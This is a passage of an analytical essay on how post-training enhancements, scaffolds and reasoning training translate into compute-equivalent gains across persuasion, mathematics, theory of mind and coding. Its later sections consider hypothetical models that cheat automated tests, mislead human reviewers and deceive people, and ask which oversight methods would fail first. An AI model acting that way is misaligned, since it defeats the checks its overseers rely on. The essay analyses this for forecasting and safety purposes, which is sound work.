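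The 2024 experiment gives some support to this. Returns to model size tended to be steeper on issues where the messages had a larger average effect, such as veterans' healthcare, than on issues where opinions hardly moved, such as affirmative action. If enhancements also add more points on issues where people are easier to persuade, the gain measured in training compute may be similar across issues even though the effects differ widely.

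A limit on how persuadable people are would not cancel out in this way. Some theories of communication hold that people have strong defences against persuasion, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite these as a possible constraint on further progress. As models approached such a limit, the slope would flatten further and the calculated gains would grow, while the models' actual influence hardly changed. A very large gain in persuasion measured on a future model could therefore be a sign that models are nearing the limit.

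### Deception and covert manipulation

Persuasion in these experiments means arguing for a position. Deception means deliberately causing someone to believe something false, and covert manipulation means influencing people in ways they don't notice or would object to if they did, such as by exploiting a fear or a lonely person's trust. A model could be good at one of these and poor at the others, so the gains above apply only to persuasion.

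In the one direct test of deception, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1-405B to use made-up information in some conversations. Compared with the ordinary information prompt, this raised the share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points and lowered the persuasive effect by 0.73 points, though the drop in persuasion was not statistically significant. It is equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 0.35, which is indistinguishable from 1, or no change. Across all their conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with more persuasion when the total number of claims was held constant.

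The researchers conclude that inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of fact-heavy argument than a cause of its success. This seems right for the conversations they studied, but the instruction hardly changed how often the model made false claims, so it was a weak test of lying. A skilled deceiver would also carefully choose a few false claims, and these are hard to detect in an average over thousands of conversations.

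This work provides even less evidence about covert manipulation. The closest comparison is between the information prompt and prompts that rely more on psychology, such as storytelling or telling people that others like them agree. The psychological prompts were less persuasive than the information prompt. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such strategies may work worse for an AI than for a person, perhaps because people see an AI as less empathetic. The conversations also lasted only about ten minutes, so they can't show what a model could achieve with someone who talks to it every day for months.

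The experiments also don't test whether a model can convince someone checking its work that a wrong answer is right, an ability that is important to oversight. Getting an expert to approve a faulty proof is different from moving a layperson's opinion on a policy by 10 points, because the expert can examine the steps. The gains for this ability may be larger or smaller than those for political persuasion.

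### Scaffolds for social reasoning

Manipulating someone well presumably requires understanding what they believe and want. Researchers have measured this skill more often than manipulation itself, by asking models questions about characters in short stories. Gong and colleagues found that longer thinking helped only modestly on such questions and sometimes hurt on the hardest ones.

Scaffolds can help far more. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had stronger models build scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its parameters. The stronger models could test and revise their scaffolds on 5% of the questions from four theory-of-mind benchmarks. On the full set of 3,900 questions, the best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy from 49% to 91%, and every set-up the researchers tried improved accuracy to some degree.

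Little of this improvement came from better social reasoning by the model. The successful scaffolds identified which benchmark a question came from, handed parts of the problem to ordinary code, and forced answers into the required format. In the BigToM benchmark, the answer depends on whether a character saw something change. A program can apply that rule without any insight into people, and the best scaffolds reduced the whole benchmark to such rules. The remaining errors were concentrated in questions that code handles less easily, such as those about what one character thinks another thinks, and those that require inferring someone's goals from their actions.

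The gain did not come from asking GPT-5.4-mini to reason for longer. A weaker model also gained more than Gemini 3.5 Flash, a stronger model that started from a higher score and had less room to improve.

Any compute-equivalent gain for such a scaffold would apply to a combined system of code and model that answers a fixed type of puzzle. A scaffold that works by recognising the benchmark would not work in a real conversation, where the other person's beliefs are not listed as answer options.

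## Why gains differ, and how they add up

Researchers have suggested several reasons why one enhancement helps some abilities far more than others, and most of them fit mathematics equally well. In mathematics, a computer can check the answers, a solution takes many steps, a calculator supplies something the bare model lacks, and plain models in 2022 had barely begun to improve on the hard problems. Large gains in mathematics therefore do little to show which reason is right. Tasks where the reasons predict different results provide more useful evidence.

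### Answers a computer can check

Reinforcement learning works best on tasks where a program can check the answers. Scoring a short story, for example, requires human readers or another model's judgement, which is slower or less reliable. Epoch AI argues that this partly explains why reasoning training helped so much more in mathematics and programming than elsewhere. It also says developers have put more effort into those subjects because success in them impresses people and, in programming, makes money. In August 2025 it expected the benefits to spread to other subjects but to stay larger where answers are easier to check.

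The best direct evidence is a 2022 experiment by Haluptzok and colleagues, which Davidson and colleagues describe. A small model learned programming from solutions that a larger model had written. Training on unchecked solutions raised its score from 7.5% to 21.5%. Training on solutions that a Python interpreter had verified raised it from 7.5% to 38.2%, more than twice the gain.

Two of Epoch AI's results don't fit its account, since reasoning models did well on AidanBench's open-ended questions and on the visual test VPCT. GeoBench doesn't fit the checking argument either, because reasoning models showed little improvement on it even though a program can easily measure how far a guess is from the place in the photograph. Epoch AI suspects that developers had optimised their models less for this task. If so, the gain depends on which tasks developers choose to train on, and checkable answers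 only make a task more likely to be chosen.

*Breaking Barriers* (2025) supports this reading. In models trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy rose more than 3.5 times as much, in relative terms, on tasks from the training domain as on other tasks. Relative figures exaggerate such gaps when the starting scores differ, but the same pattern appeared in every setting tested.

*Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) found more transfer. Training an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on 363 long tasks that required several tools improved its score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, even though none of the tasks involved software engineering. The trained model was better at forming goals, sticking to them, keeping track of its situation and checking its work. The researchers say only controlled comparisons could establish the cause of the improvement.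 Habits that help with any long task may transfer better than skill at a particular kind of problem.

### Many steps in sequence

A model does a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than this allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them. Davidson and colleagues use this to explain why chain-of-thought prompting helps most with arithmetic and logic.

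This explanation accounts for differences in gains from prompting, which checkable answers can't explain because prompting involves no training signal. Step-by-step prompts raised PaLM's scores most on letter concatenation and arithmetic, so the gains in mathematics began before developers used reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

This explanation fits other cases badly. HiToM's questions about nested beliefs seem to need several steps in sequence, yet more thinking lowered o3's score, though a limit on output may have contributed. Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 scaffold by Yao and colleagues, makes a model propose several next steps, rate them, and search through the promising ones. It beat chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting on a number puzzle and small crosswords, as the explanation predicts, but also on creative writing, which has no fixed chain of steps. Davidson and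 colleagues had too little data to convert these results into training compute. They estimate that the search used about 100 times as much inference compute.

### A missing interface

Some tasks, such as software repair and web browsing, are possible only with tools. For that reason, Lifland and colleagues doubted in 2024 that a future GPT-6 without internet access would beat GPT-4 with access at tasks that require acting online. Arguing with someone requires only text, so most persuasion experiments lack this source of gains.

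A model can keep improving after it gets a tool. OpenAI's WebGPT is a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned in 2021 to answer questions with a web browser. Davidson and colleagues report that training it on eight times as many human demonstrations helped more than increasing the model from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters, a gain equivalent to about 13 times the training compute. Every model in that comparison already had the browser, so the gain came from learning to use it well.

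WebGPT's largest gain, more than 220, was on TruthfulQA and came from combining the browser with a reward model that picked the best of several answers. InstructGPT also had one of its largest gains on TruthfulQA, without a browser. This suggests that scaling alone does little to improve scores on this test, which would inflate the gain from any technique that helps.

### Drawing out abilities or teaching them

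Some enhancements may only bring out what a model already learned in pre-training. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* defends this view, comparing post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team keeps mostly the same chassis and engine but makes the car much faster by changing its aerodynamics. Its example is the open model OLMoE, whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 after better post-training with nearly the same pre-training.

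The main evidence is that relatively few examples can be enough. Developers previously fine-tuned models on up to 14.3 million mathematics examples, but Interconnects points out that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can now reach much higher scores. That seems too few to teach a model mathematics from nothing, so the training probably strengthened methods the model had learned from its pre-training text.

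On this view, an enhancement should bring large gains when the training text covered an ability that the model rarely uses, and small gains when the text didn't cover it. Removing refusals from gpt-oss is the clearest example, because it mostly exposed what the model already knew. Enhancements should do less for laboratory skills that people rarely write down.

Microsoft researchers fine-tuned Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model, on 6 million answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and it roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the gain equals that from about 10 times the training compute. They note that the method needs a better model as the teacher, so it can't improve the best model in the world. This fits less well with the idea that post-training only draws out latent abilities, because the quality of the teacher should then matter much less.

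Researchers could test the elicitation view by removing a subject from the pre-training text, training a model, and then giving it a small amount of post-training on that subject. If it soon matched a model pre-trained with the subject included, post-training must have taught it something new, which would refute the view. Without such an experiment, the view is hard to test. Interconnects says that nobody can easily tell when a skill is entirely new, and that it is safer to assume the model has seen it before. Under that assumption, a defender can count almost any quick improvement as elicitation.

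### Little room left

An enhancement can't add 20 points to a score of 90%, but its compute-equivalent gain can still be large, because extra training compute also adds few points near the top. On a sigmoid curve from 0 to 100%, rising from 90% to 95% takes as much extra compute as rising from 50% to about 68%. A high starting score therefore explains small improvements in points better than it explains small compute-equivalent gains.

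Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested whether models with more room to improve benefit more. They had GPT-5.4 automatically revise a coding scaffold and used the result with other models on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The scaffold added 10.1 percentage points to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at 51.7%, and 6.3 to Qwen-3.6-Plus, which started at 56.2%. It added only 2.3 points to GPT-5.4 at its medium and extra-high reasoning settings.

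How well the scaffold suited the model and its time limit seems to have mattered at least as much as how much room the model had to improve. Lin and colleagues conclude that models further from saturation rely more on the scaffold, but Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, the weakest at 36.5%, gained only 5.1 points, the least of the three models from other developers. GPT-5.4 gained 7.3 points at its high reasoning setting, the setting at which the scaffold had evolved.

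Lifland and colleagues speculate that enhancements can greatly improve abilities that models lack, such as mathematics and long-term planning, but only somewhat improve those they already have, such as translation and code. This is plausible for translation. Code is harder to classify because repairing a large project also takes long-term planning, and scaffolds have since greatly improved models' performance on such repairs.

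### Why gains should not be multiplied

Multiplying the gains of two enhancements, so that gains of 5 and 10 give 50 together, assumes that their improvements in points add up. On a straight scaling curve with slope s, improvements of d₁ and d₂ points have gains of 10^(d₁/s) and 10^(d₂/s), and the product is 10^((d₁+d₂)/s). Davidson and colleagues suspect that the improvements usually don't add up, partly because multiplying many gains soon gives absurdly large totals. They couldn't test this properly, because few studies measure enhancements both separately and together.

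AlphaCode is one of the few systems with results for each added enhancement. The plain version already generated many candidate programs, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem, and submitted ten of the rest. The researchers added six techniques in turn to a model with about a billion parameters. The table, from Davidson and colleagues' survey, gives the share of problems the model solved with 1,000 candidates per problem.

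| Technique added | What it does | Problems solved | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 6.7% | |
| Masked-word training | Has the model also practise filling in hidden words | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering | Makes the model's token probabilities smoother or sharper during fine-tuning | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings | Adds topic labels and difficulty ratings to each problem | 6.8% | −0.9 |
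| Value conditioning | Marks each training program as correct or incorrect | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD | Gives more weight to tokens the model already considers likely | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Clustering | Groups programs by behaviour and submits one from each large group | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Value conditioning and GOLD together added 5.6 points, slightly more than the total improvement of 5.5. The other four enhancements nearly cancelled each other out. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) explains that value conditioning let the model learn from incorrect programs, which could otherwise have misled it. Value conditioning, the most useful addition, therefore relied on automatically checking whether programs were correct.

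Each change in the table also depends on the order of the steps. Tags and ratings lowered the score after tempering, but they might have raised it on their own. Clustering may need more than 1,000 candidates, the smallest of the four numbers that the researchers tried. So a technique that adds nothing here may still help in a different setup.

### A scaffold taken apart

Lin and colleagues started with a minimal scaffold that had only a command line. In each of ten rounds, GPT-5.4 attempted the tasks, analysed its failures and edited the scaffold, and the system reverted edits that didn't work as predicted. The scaffold's score rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. The researchers then tested each part of the finished scaffold by adding it alone to the original.

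| Part added to the original scaffold | All 89 tasks | Change in points | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.7% | | 51.7% |
| Long-term memory | 75.3% | +5.6 | 63.3% |
| Tools | 73.0% | +3.3 | 46.7% |
| Middleware | 71.9% | +2.2 | 50.0% |
| System prompt | 67.4% | −2.3 | 46.7% |
| All four | 77.0% | +7.3 | 53.3% |

The memory held 12 lessons from earlier failures. The tools consisted of a much larger command-line program that showed the model relevant hints from nearby files. The middleware, code that runs between the model and its tools, forced a final check before the agent could finish. The system prompt contained 79 lines of general working rules, many of which made sense only alongside the other parts.

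The gains from the three helpful parts add up to 11.1 points, or 8.8 after subtracting the system prompt's loss, but the whole scaffold added only 7.3. Nobody has measured how many points plain models gain on this benchmark per tenfold increase in training compute. If they gained 10, the three helpful parts would be equivalent to multiplying training compute by about 3.6, 2.1 and 1.7. The product of these gains is about 13, while the whole scaffold's gain would be about 5.4.

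Lin and colleagues trace the shortfall to overlap. The memory, the middleware and the system prompt all push the agent to check its work before finishing, so together they make it repeat checks and waste time. The shortfall was largest on the hard tasks, where memory alone added 11.6 points and the full scaffold only 1.6. GPT-5.4 was also poor at predicting such conflicts. It was about five times better than chance at predicting which tasks an edit would fix, but only about twice as good as chance at predicting which tasks it would break.

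With 89 tasks, 5.6 points is only five tasks and 2.2 points is two, so chance could change the ranking of the parts. The researchers also selected the best of ten versions on the same tasks they used for scoring, which probably inflates the total. On SWE-bench Verified, which they did not use for selection, the finished scaffold scored 75.6% and used 12% fewer tokens than the minimal one, which scored 75.2%.

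Fully measuring how four parts combine would take 16 tests, one for each possible combination, and Lin and colleagues ran six. AlphaCode's six techniques would take 64. The number of tests needed may explain why good evidence about combinations is rare.

### When the base model grows

Some enhancements work only once a model is large enough. Solved examples in a prompt did little for the smaller versions of GPT-3, but the larger versions could learn a task from them. Others help less as models become more capable. According to Lifland and colleagues, OpenAI has said that fine-tuning helps GPT-4 less than it helped GPT-3.5. Reward-model selection likewise made frontier models only slightly more persuasive.

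Josephson's distinction, from research on pre-training, is more systematic. It separates improvements that work at any size from those that need scale. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that work, gives examples of both. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a stable range, helped small networks in 2016 and still helps today. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to do little for the small models of 2019 but became important as models grew. Sanderson and colleagues put the Transformer's gain between 20 and 50 and class it as needing scale.

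*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that two scale-dependent changes, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction, could account for most progress in training algorithms between 2017 and 2023. It also finds that the measured rate of progress depends on the reference model, so a new method can seem to give an unlimited gain over one older method and no gain over another.

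Both studies concern pre-training, and Josephson expects post-training to behave quite differently because it often involves small models and many experiments. Still, any compute-equivalent gain depends on the reference model. Researchers have measured post-training enhancements against different baselines at different scales, so multiplying their gains combines numbers that don't share a reference model.

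Developers can also build an enhancement into the next model. InstructGPT's methods are now standard, and reasoning models write out their steps without a special prompt. The benefits of coding scaffolds seem to be getting built in too, since scaffolds now differ less on SWE-bench Verified. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents and found that mini-SWE-agent's reported results are in the same range as those of programs a thousand times longer. The scores come from different models and dates, so the comparison is rough. Barbaste and colleagues think the extra code is mainly for safety, error recovery and cost control.

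An enhancement that is already built into a new model has a measured gain near 1 on that model, and forecasters can mistakenly count its original gain twice. Suppose an enhancement has a gain of 10, and the next model has the enhancement built in and ten times as much training compute. It performs like a model of the old kind, without the enhancement, trained with 100 times as much compute. A forecaster who multiplies by the enhancement's gain again would expect the equivalent of 1,000 times as much compute, which is ten times too high. This mistake is easiest to make in mathematics and coding, where developers have been quickest to build enhancements into their models.

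### An attempt to forecast the total

In March 2024, Lifland and colleagues published an attempt to forecast how far enhancements would improve a model after its release. The question matters most for open-weight or stolen models. Besides a single gain on an "average task", they gave each technique a subjective score for how well it combined with earlier ones. They then totalled the gains within five categories and combined the categories with a formula:

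total gain = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13

C₀ is the largest category total, C₁ the next largest, and so on. Each later category counts for less because its exponent is 0.6 times the previous one. Lifland and colleagues call the value 0.6 arbitrary.

By late 2023 their category totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these would give a gain of about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000. The total gain grew roughly tenfold each year. With other constants they thought defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, it grew about 4 to 40 times a year.

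The constant is based partly on one surprising case. GPT-3.5 with LATS and ReAct together seemed to gain about 1,850 on HotpotQA, compared with about 1,600 from multiplying the separate gains of 400 and 4. But the gain of 400 for LATS was measured against ReAct, and the gain of 4 for ReAct was measured against a plain prompt. By definition, the two improvements had to add up to the total improvement from the plain prompt to LATS. The case therefore doesn't seem to be evidence that separate enhancements combine well.

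Lifland and colleagues also argue that the gains from enhancements are limited. They think it practically impossible to enhance GPT-2 until it matches GPT-4 at competitive programming, which would keep the gain there below 10,000. Yet their formula gives a total for an average task that is more than four times that limit.

Lifland and colleagues judged the data insufficient for a real forecast. Few papers report combinations of enhancements, and the published gains come from tests on which each technique did well. Newer techniques also tend to use more compute per answer, which accounts for part of the trend. The data can hide diminishing returns too, because researchers keep moving to larger models instead of adding more enhancements to an old one. Other errors push the estimate down, such as leaving out techniques whose gain nobody could calculate. Lifland and colleagues guessed that the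 errors roughly cancel but had no way to check.

As a remedy, they proposed running many combinations of enhancements on fixed models and measuring performance directly. For long-range forecasts, they tentatively recommended tracking raw scores instead of compute-equivalent gains.

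## Whether unequal gains widen or close the gaps between capabilities

Raw scores are enough to track one capability, but comparing when two capabilities will arrive requires a common unit, training compute. If unenhanced models reach a capability at training compute T, an enhancement with a gain of g lets models reach it at T/g.

Two capabilities that matter especially to alignment are cheating automated tests, by writing code that passes them without doing the job, and misleading human reviewers into approving bad work. Suppose that models without post-training enhancements would learn to cheat tests at 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute and to mislead reviewers at 10²⁸. These thresholds are invented, and the real order may be the reverse.

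| Gain for cheating tests | Gain for misleading reviewers | Models can cheat tests at | Models can mislead reviewers at | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no enhancement) | 1 (no enhancement) | 10²⁷ | 10²⁸ | tenfold |
| 10 | 10 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | tenfold |
| 10 | 100 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | none |
| 100 | 10 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | hundredfold |

Before the enhancement, misleading reviewers needed more training compute than cheating on tests. The enhancement narrows this gap if it helps more with misleading reviewers and widens it if it helps more with cheating on tests.

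An enhancement can also reverse the order in which models gain two capabilities. With gains of 10 for cheating tests and 1,000 for misleading reviewers, models learn to mislead reviewers at 10²⁵ FLOP and to cheat tests at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the gap is still tenfold. The gap narrows only if the lagging capability's gain exceeds the other's by a factor smaller than the square of the original gap, here 10² = 100.

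Redwood Research estimates that a year of AI progress is worth about 15 times more effective compute. At that rate, a tenfold gap lasts about ten months and a hundredfold gap about twenty.

### Where the calculation breaks down

T/g is correct only if the gain is the same at every model size, or if researchers measured it at the size where the capability arrives. Suppose they measure a gain of 10 for misleading reviewers at 10²⁴ FLOP. If the gain stays at 10, the capability arrives at 10²⁷. If it doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, the capability arrives at about 2 × 10²⁶, where the gain is about 49. If it halves with every tenfold increase, it falls below 1 before the model gets close to the threshold, and the enhancement doesn't bring the capability forward.

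The thresholds are also unknown. No one has trained a series of plain models until they could reliably mislead expert reviewers, so T for that capability is a guess. Even a threshold that sounds definite can depend on the test. Frontier models are more persuasive than elite debaters in text conversations, but not when their replies must be as short and slow as a person's. For agent tasks, T may not exist. In that case, researchers can find only the compute at which the enhanced model succeeds.

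The published gains are also too noisy to distinguish the cases in the table. If each estimate is independently off by a factor of 5, the ratio between two gains is typically off by a factor of about 10, which is as large as the gap in the example.

### Why raw scores and compute rank the domains differently

The ranking of domains depends on whether researchers count points or training compute. The table compares some of the better-measured enhancements.

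| Enhancement and test | Change in score | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning training and longer thinking, MATH Level 5 | +34 points | about 10 to 100 |
| Reasoning training and longer thinking, GPQA Diamond | +24 points | about 10 to 100 |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4, METR's agent tasks | +26 points | about 10 |
| Richer scaffold for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | +10 points | unknown |
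| Reward model that picks replies, political persuasion | +2.3 points | about 29 |
| Prompt that asks for facts, political persuasion | +2.3 points | about 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, political persuasion | +0.3 points (not significant) | about 1.5 |

Mathematics gained about 15 times as many points as persuasion gained from its two best techniques. The gains from those two persuasion techniques are equivalent to nearly three times as much training compute as the central estimate for reasoning models, but less than the higher estimate. Supervised fine-tuning for persuasion produced the smallest gain on both measures.

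The rankings differ because ten times more training compute adds about 17 points on MATH Level 5 but only 1.59 points of persuasion. The 34-point gain in mathematics therefore equals the effect of two tenfold increases in compute, and the 2.3-point gain in persuasion equals that of about one and a half. The comparison changes again when gains are expressed as proportions. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training made models up to 51% more persuasive.

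*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI, explains why points are hard to compare. A test can usually rank models correctly, but it can't show how much better one is than another. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4.

A compute-equivalent gain avoids part of this problem because it depends only on which unenhanced model matches the enhanced one. If two models get the same exam mark, they also get the same percentile and the same log-odds, so changing the scale doesn't change the match. The scale can still affect the estimate when researchers fit a curve between or beyond the models they tested, because the curve's shape depends on the scale.

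Raw points are the better measure of how much an enhancement changes the model people use today, but compute-equivalent gains better show how far it moves a threshold. Neither is enough to predict which capability arrives first, because that also depends on how much further each one has to improve.

Suppose a model needs 34 more points to cross a threshold in mathematics and 5 more to cross one in persuasion, and an enhancement adds 17 points in mathematics and 2.29 in persuasion. If a model needs r more points without the enhancement, the enhancement adds d points, and the score rises by s points with each tenfold increase in training compute, then the enhanced model needs 10^((r−d)/s) times as much training compute to reach the threshold.

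| | Mathematics | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Extra compute needed without the enhancement | 100 times | about 1,400 times |
| Compute-equivalent gain | 10 | about 28 |
| Extra compute needed with the enhancement | 10 times | about 50 times |

Persuasion gains more from post-training enhancements but still reaches its threshold later. Its performance rises slowly with training compute, which makes its gain large but also means it needs much more compute to reach the threshold. The enhancements narrow the gap between the two capabilities from a factor of 14 to a factor of 5.

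### One underlying ability or many

If enhancements mostly improve some general ability, their gains should be similar across capabilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce roughly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve everything at once. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers do unrelated work on each because customers want models that can do many things.

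The evidence for a general ability is fairly strong. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved on about 90% of the benchmarks it checked, and judges this broader than the effect of many earlier enhancements. In a separate analysis, it found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for those in different categories. Some of these correlations are inflated because the models were released years apart, and almost any benchmark would rank GPT-2 below Claude Opus 4.5.

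Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how much a single number can explain. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is a sigmoid that ranges from 0 to 100%. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions explained 81% of the variation on average.

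They also estimated that capability, C, rises by k for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute, with k averaging 0.168 in three families of Llama models. In their model, an enhancement that raises C by Δ is therefore equivalent to multiplying training compute by exp(Δ/k). This factor doesn't depend on the benchmark's difficulty or steepness, so the gain measured in training compute is the same on every test.

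GPT-4o has an estimated capability of 1.77 and o1-high 2.28. The difference of 0.51 is equivalent to about 21 times as much training compute, or between 13 and 70 times with the highest and lowest values of k. That is somewhat more than the roughly 10-fold gain Epoch AI estimated on mathematics and science tests, but it includes every change between the two models, and k comes from a different developer's models.

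Equal gains don't make capabilities arrive together. If two benchmarks differ in difficulty by 0.39 on Ho and colleagues' scale, the harder one takes ten times as much training compute to reach. A general enhancement lowers both compute thresholds by the same factor, so the tenfold gap remains.

A general enhancement can still make several capabilities arrive at once if it appears suddenly. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and models without enhancements would cross two capability thresholds at 2 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Scaling alone would take the developer past the thresholds one at a time. An enhancement equivalent to ten times the training compute for both capabilities would take the existing model past both at once. Reasoning training came close to this pattern, because it raised scores in mathematics, science and programming within months.

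The evidence that models have separate abilities comes from benchmark scores that a single number for each model fails to predict. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, while Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic put more work into code and Google DeepMind put more into images.

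*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar pattern. One general component accounts for about half of the variation in scores, and a smaller one separates models that are good at agent tasks but weak at images and advanced mathematics. The models that best fit this description were all Claude models, which suggests that a developer's priorities shape what its models are good at. The smaller component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence. Epoch AI gives more weight to developers' spending on specialised training data, such as simulated workplaces for particular industries, because developers would need less of this data if skills transferred easily.

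*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these analyses, covers more than 4,000 open models on six benchmarks. It separates general ability from the skill specific to each benchmark. General ability rose reliably with model size, by about 1.05 units on the study's ability scale for every tenfold increase in parameters. Most of the specific skills hardly changed with size, although the one for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, was an exception.

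Instruction tuning affected the specific skills much more unevenly. Models that used a chat template, a sign of such tuning, scored 1.82 units higher on the skill specific to IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions. They scored 1.03 units lower on the skill specific to MuSR, which tests looser reasoning, though this estimate was much less stable. Instruction tuning may not have caused the lower score, because developers chose which models to tune and submit. If it did, its gain on that skill would be below 1, and models would need more training compute to reach the skill's threshold.

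Both positions are partly right, and the threshold model can combine them. An enhancement's gain on a task is the product of a shared factor and a factor specific to the task, and only the specific factor changes the gap. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Epoch AI found a gain four times as large on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. If two capabilities started tenfold apart, a fourfold difference in gains would narrow the gap to 2.5-fold or widen it to 40-fold, depending on which gained more. Either change equals about six months of progress at Redwood Research's rate.

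The specific factors may be larger outside the usual benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark designers tend to test the skills that developers are already working on, which makes progress look more general than it is. Ho and colleagues say their own benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Persuasion doesn't follow the general ranking closely. Ho and colleagues rate GPT-4.5 clearly above GPT-4o, but Hackenburg and colleagues found the March 2025 version of GPT-4o more persuasive than GPT-4.5. The capability rating may be for an earlier version of GPT-4o, which would make the comparison inexact.

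### Whether developers' effort widens the gaps

Epoch AI expects developers to keep concentrating on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Effort could also spread to other subjects. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad involved general methods for improving models on tasks that are hard to check.

Concentrating effort on one capability widens a gap only if that capability was already ahead. In 2022, plain models were much weaker at hard mathematics than at many language tests, so the first large gains in mathematics closed a gap. Further gains in mathematics can open a gap in the other direction, as in the example where the enhancement overshoots.

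Likewise, heavy investment in programming will widen the gap between cheating tests and misleading reviewers if models are closer to cheating tests, but will narrow it at first if they are closer to misleading reviewers. A forecaster therefore needs to know which threshold models are closer to, as well as which capabilities receive the most investment.

### What a single average hides

Forecasters often convert total effective compute into a single level of ability. Redwood Research, for example, guesses that each tenfold increase moves a model up by about 1.2 standard deviations among human professionals, alongside some extra speed and more copies. It bases this partly on the exam scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 0.5 standard deviations higher on the SAT, an American college admission test, and 1.2 higher on the law school admission test. On the GRE, which graduate schools use,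 it scored 1.0 higher on quantitative questions and 1.4 higher on verbal ones.

These slopes average close to 1, but the differences between them matter for compute-equivalent gains. If GPT-4 took ten times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, the low end of Redwood Research's estimate, and an enhancement adds one standard deviation on every exam, the gain would be about 5 for the verbal GRE, 7 for the law exam, 10 for the quantitative GRE and 100 for the SAT. A forecaster who used the average slope would report a gain of about 9 for all four and so predict no change in the gaps between them.

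The estimated rate of progress also depends on the averaging method. Across the capability levels that MIRI tracked from 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. A forecaster could use either figure as the general rate, but neither applies to every capability.

Redwood Research says that its estimates are speculative and that AI systems will probably have very different strengths and weaknesses from people. A model might be far beyond any human at some parts of a job by the time it matches the best experts at the whole job. In some domains, being much better than the best person may bring little extra benefit, so a large gain there would matter less once models surpass the best people.

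### Which alignment methods would fail first

Training on human ratings fails once models can mislead the raters, and training on automated tests fails once models can write code that exploits them. In both cases, training would reward the behaviour that developers want to prevent.

With the invented thresholds, equal gains of 10 make automated tests fail at 10²⁶ FLOP and human ratings at 10²⁷. Both fail earlier than scaling alone would suggest, but in the same order and still about ten months apart. If the gain is 100 for misleading reviewers and 10 for cheating tests, both methods fail at 10²⁶, and a developer who planned to rely on human reviewers after the tests failed would have no fallback. If the gains are reversed, tests fail at 10²⁵ and human ratings at 10²⁷. The first failure then comes much earlier, but developers have about twenty months to replace the tests before human ratings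 fail too.

The order also affects whether anyone notices the problem. Models that learn to cheat tests before they can mislead reviewers may be caught when a reviewer reads the code. If they learn to mislead reviewers first, their ratings go up and the failure looks like progress. Automated tests would still catch some bad code, but they wouldn't help with a misleading policy report or medical answer.

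Which case is worst depends on how developers combine the methods. If a model's code has to pass both the tests and the reviewers, bad work gets through only when the model can defeat both. Protection then lasts until the second method fails. That happens at 10²⁷ if gains are equal or the gap widens, and at 10²⁶ if the gap closes, so a closing gap is the worst case for this kind of layered system.

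Now suppose that tests check the code and reviewers check everything else. Some bad work then gets through as soon as either check fails, at 10²⁶, 10²⁶ and 10²⁵ respectively, so widening gaps are the main danger. Redwood Research makes the related point that very capable models may have many routes to a goal, so a weakness in one domain might not constrain them much. For example, a model that can't mislead a reviewer could still reach its goal through code that nobody reads.

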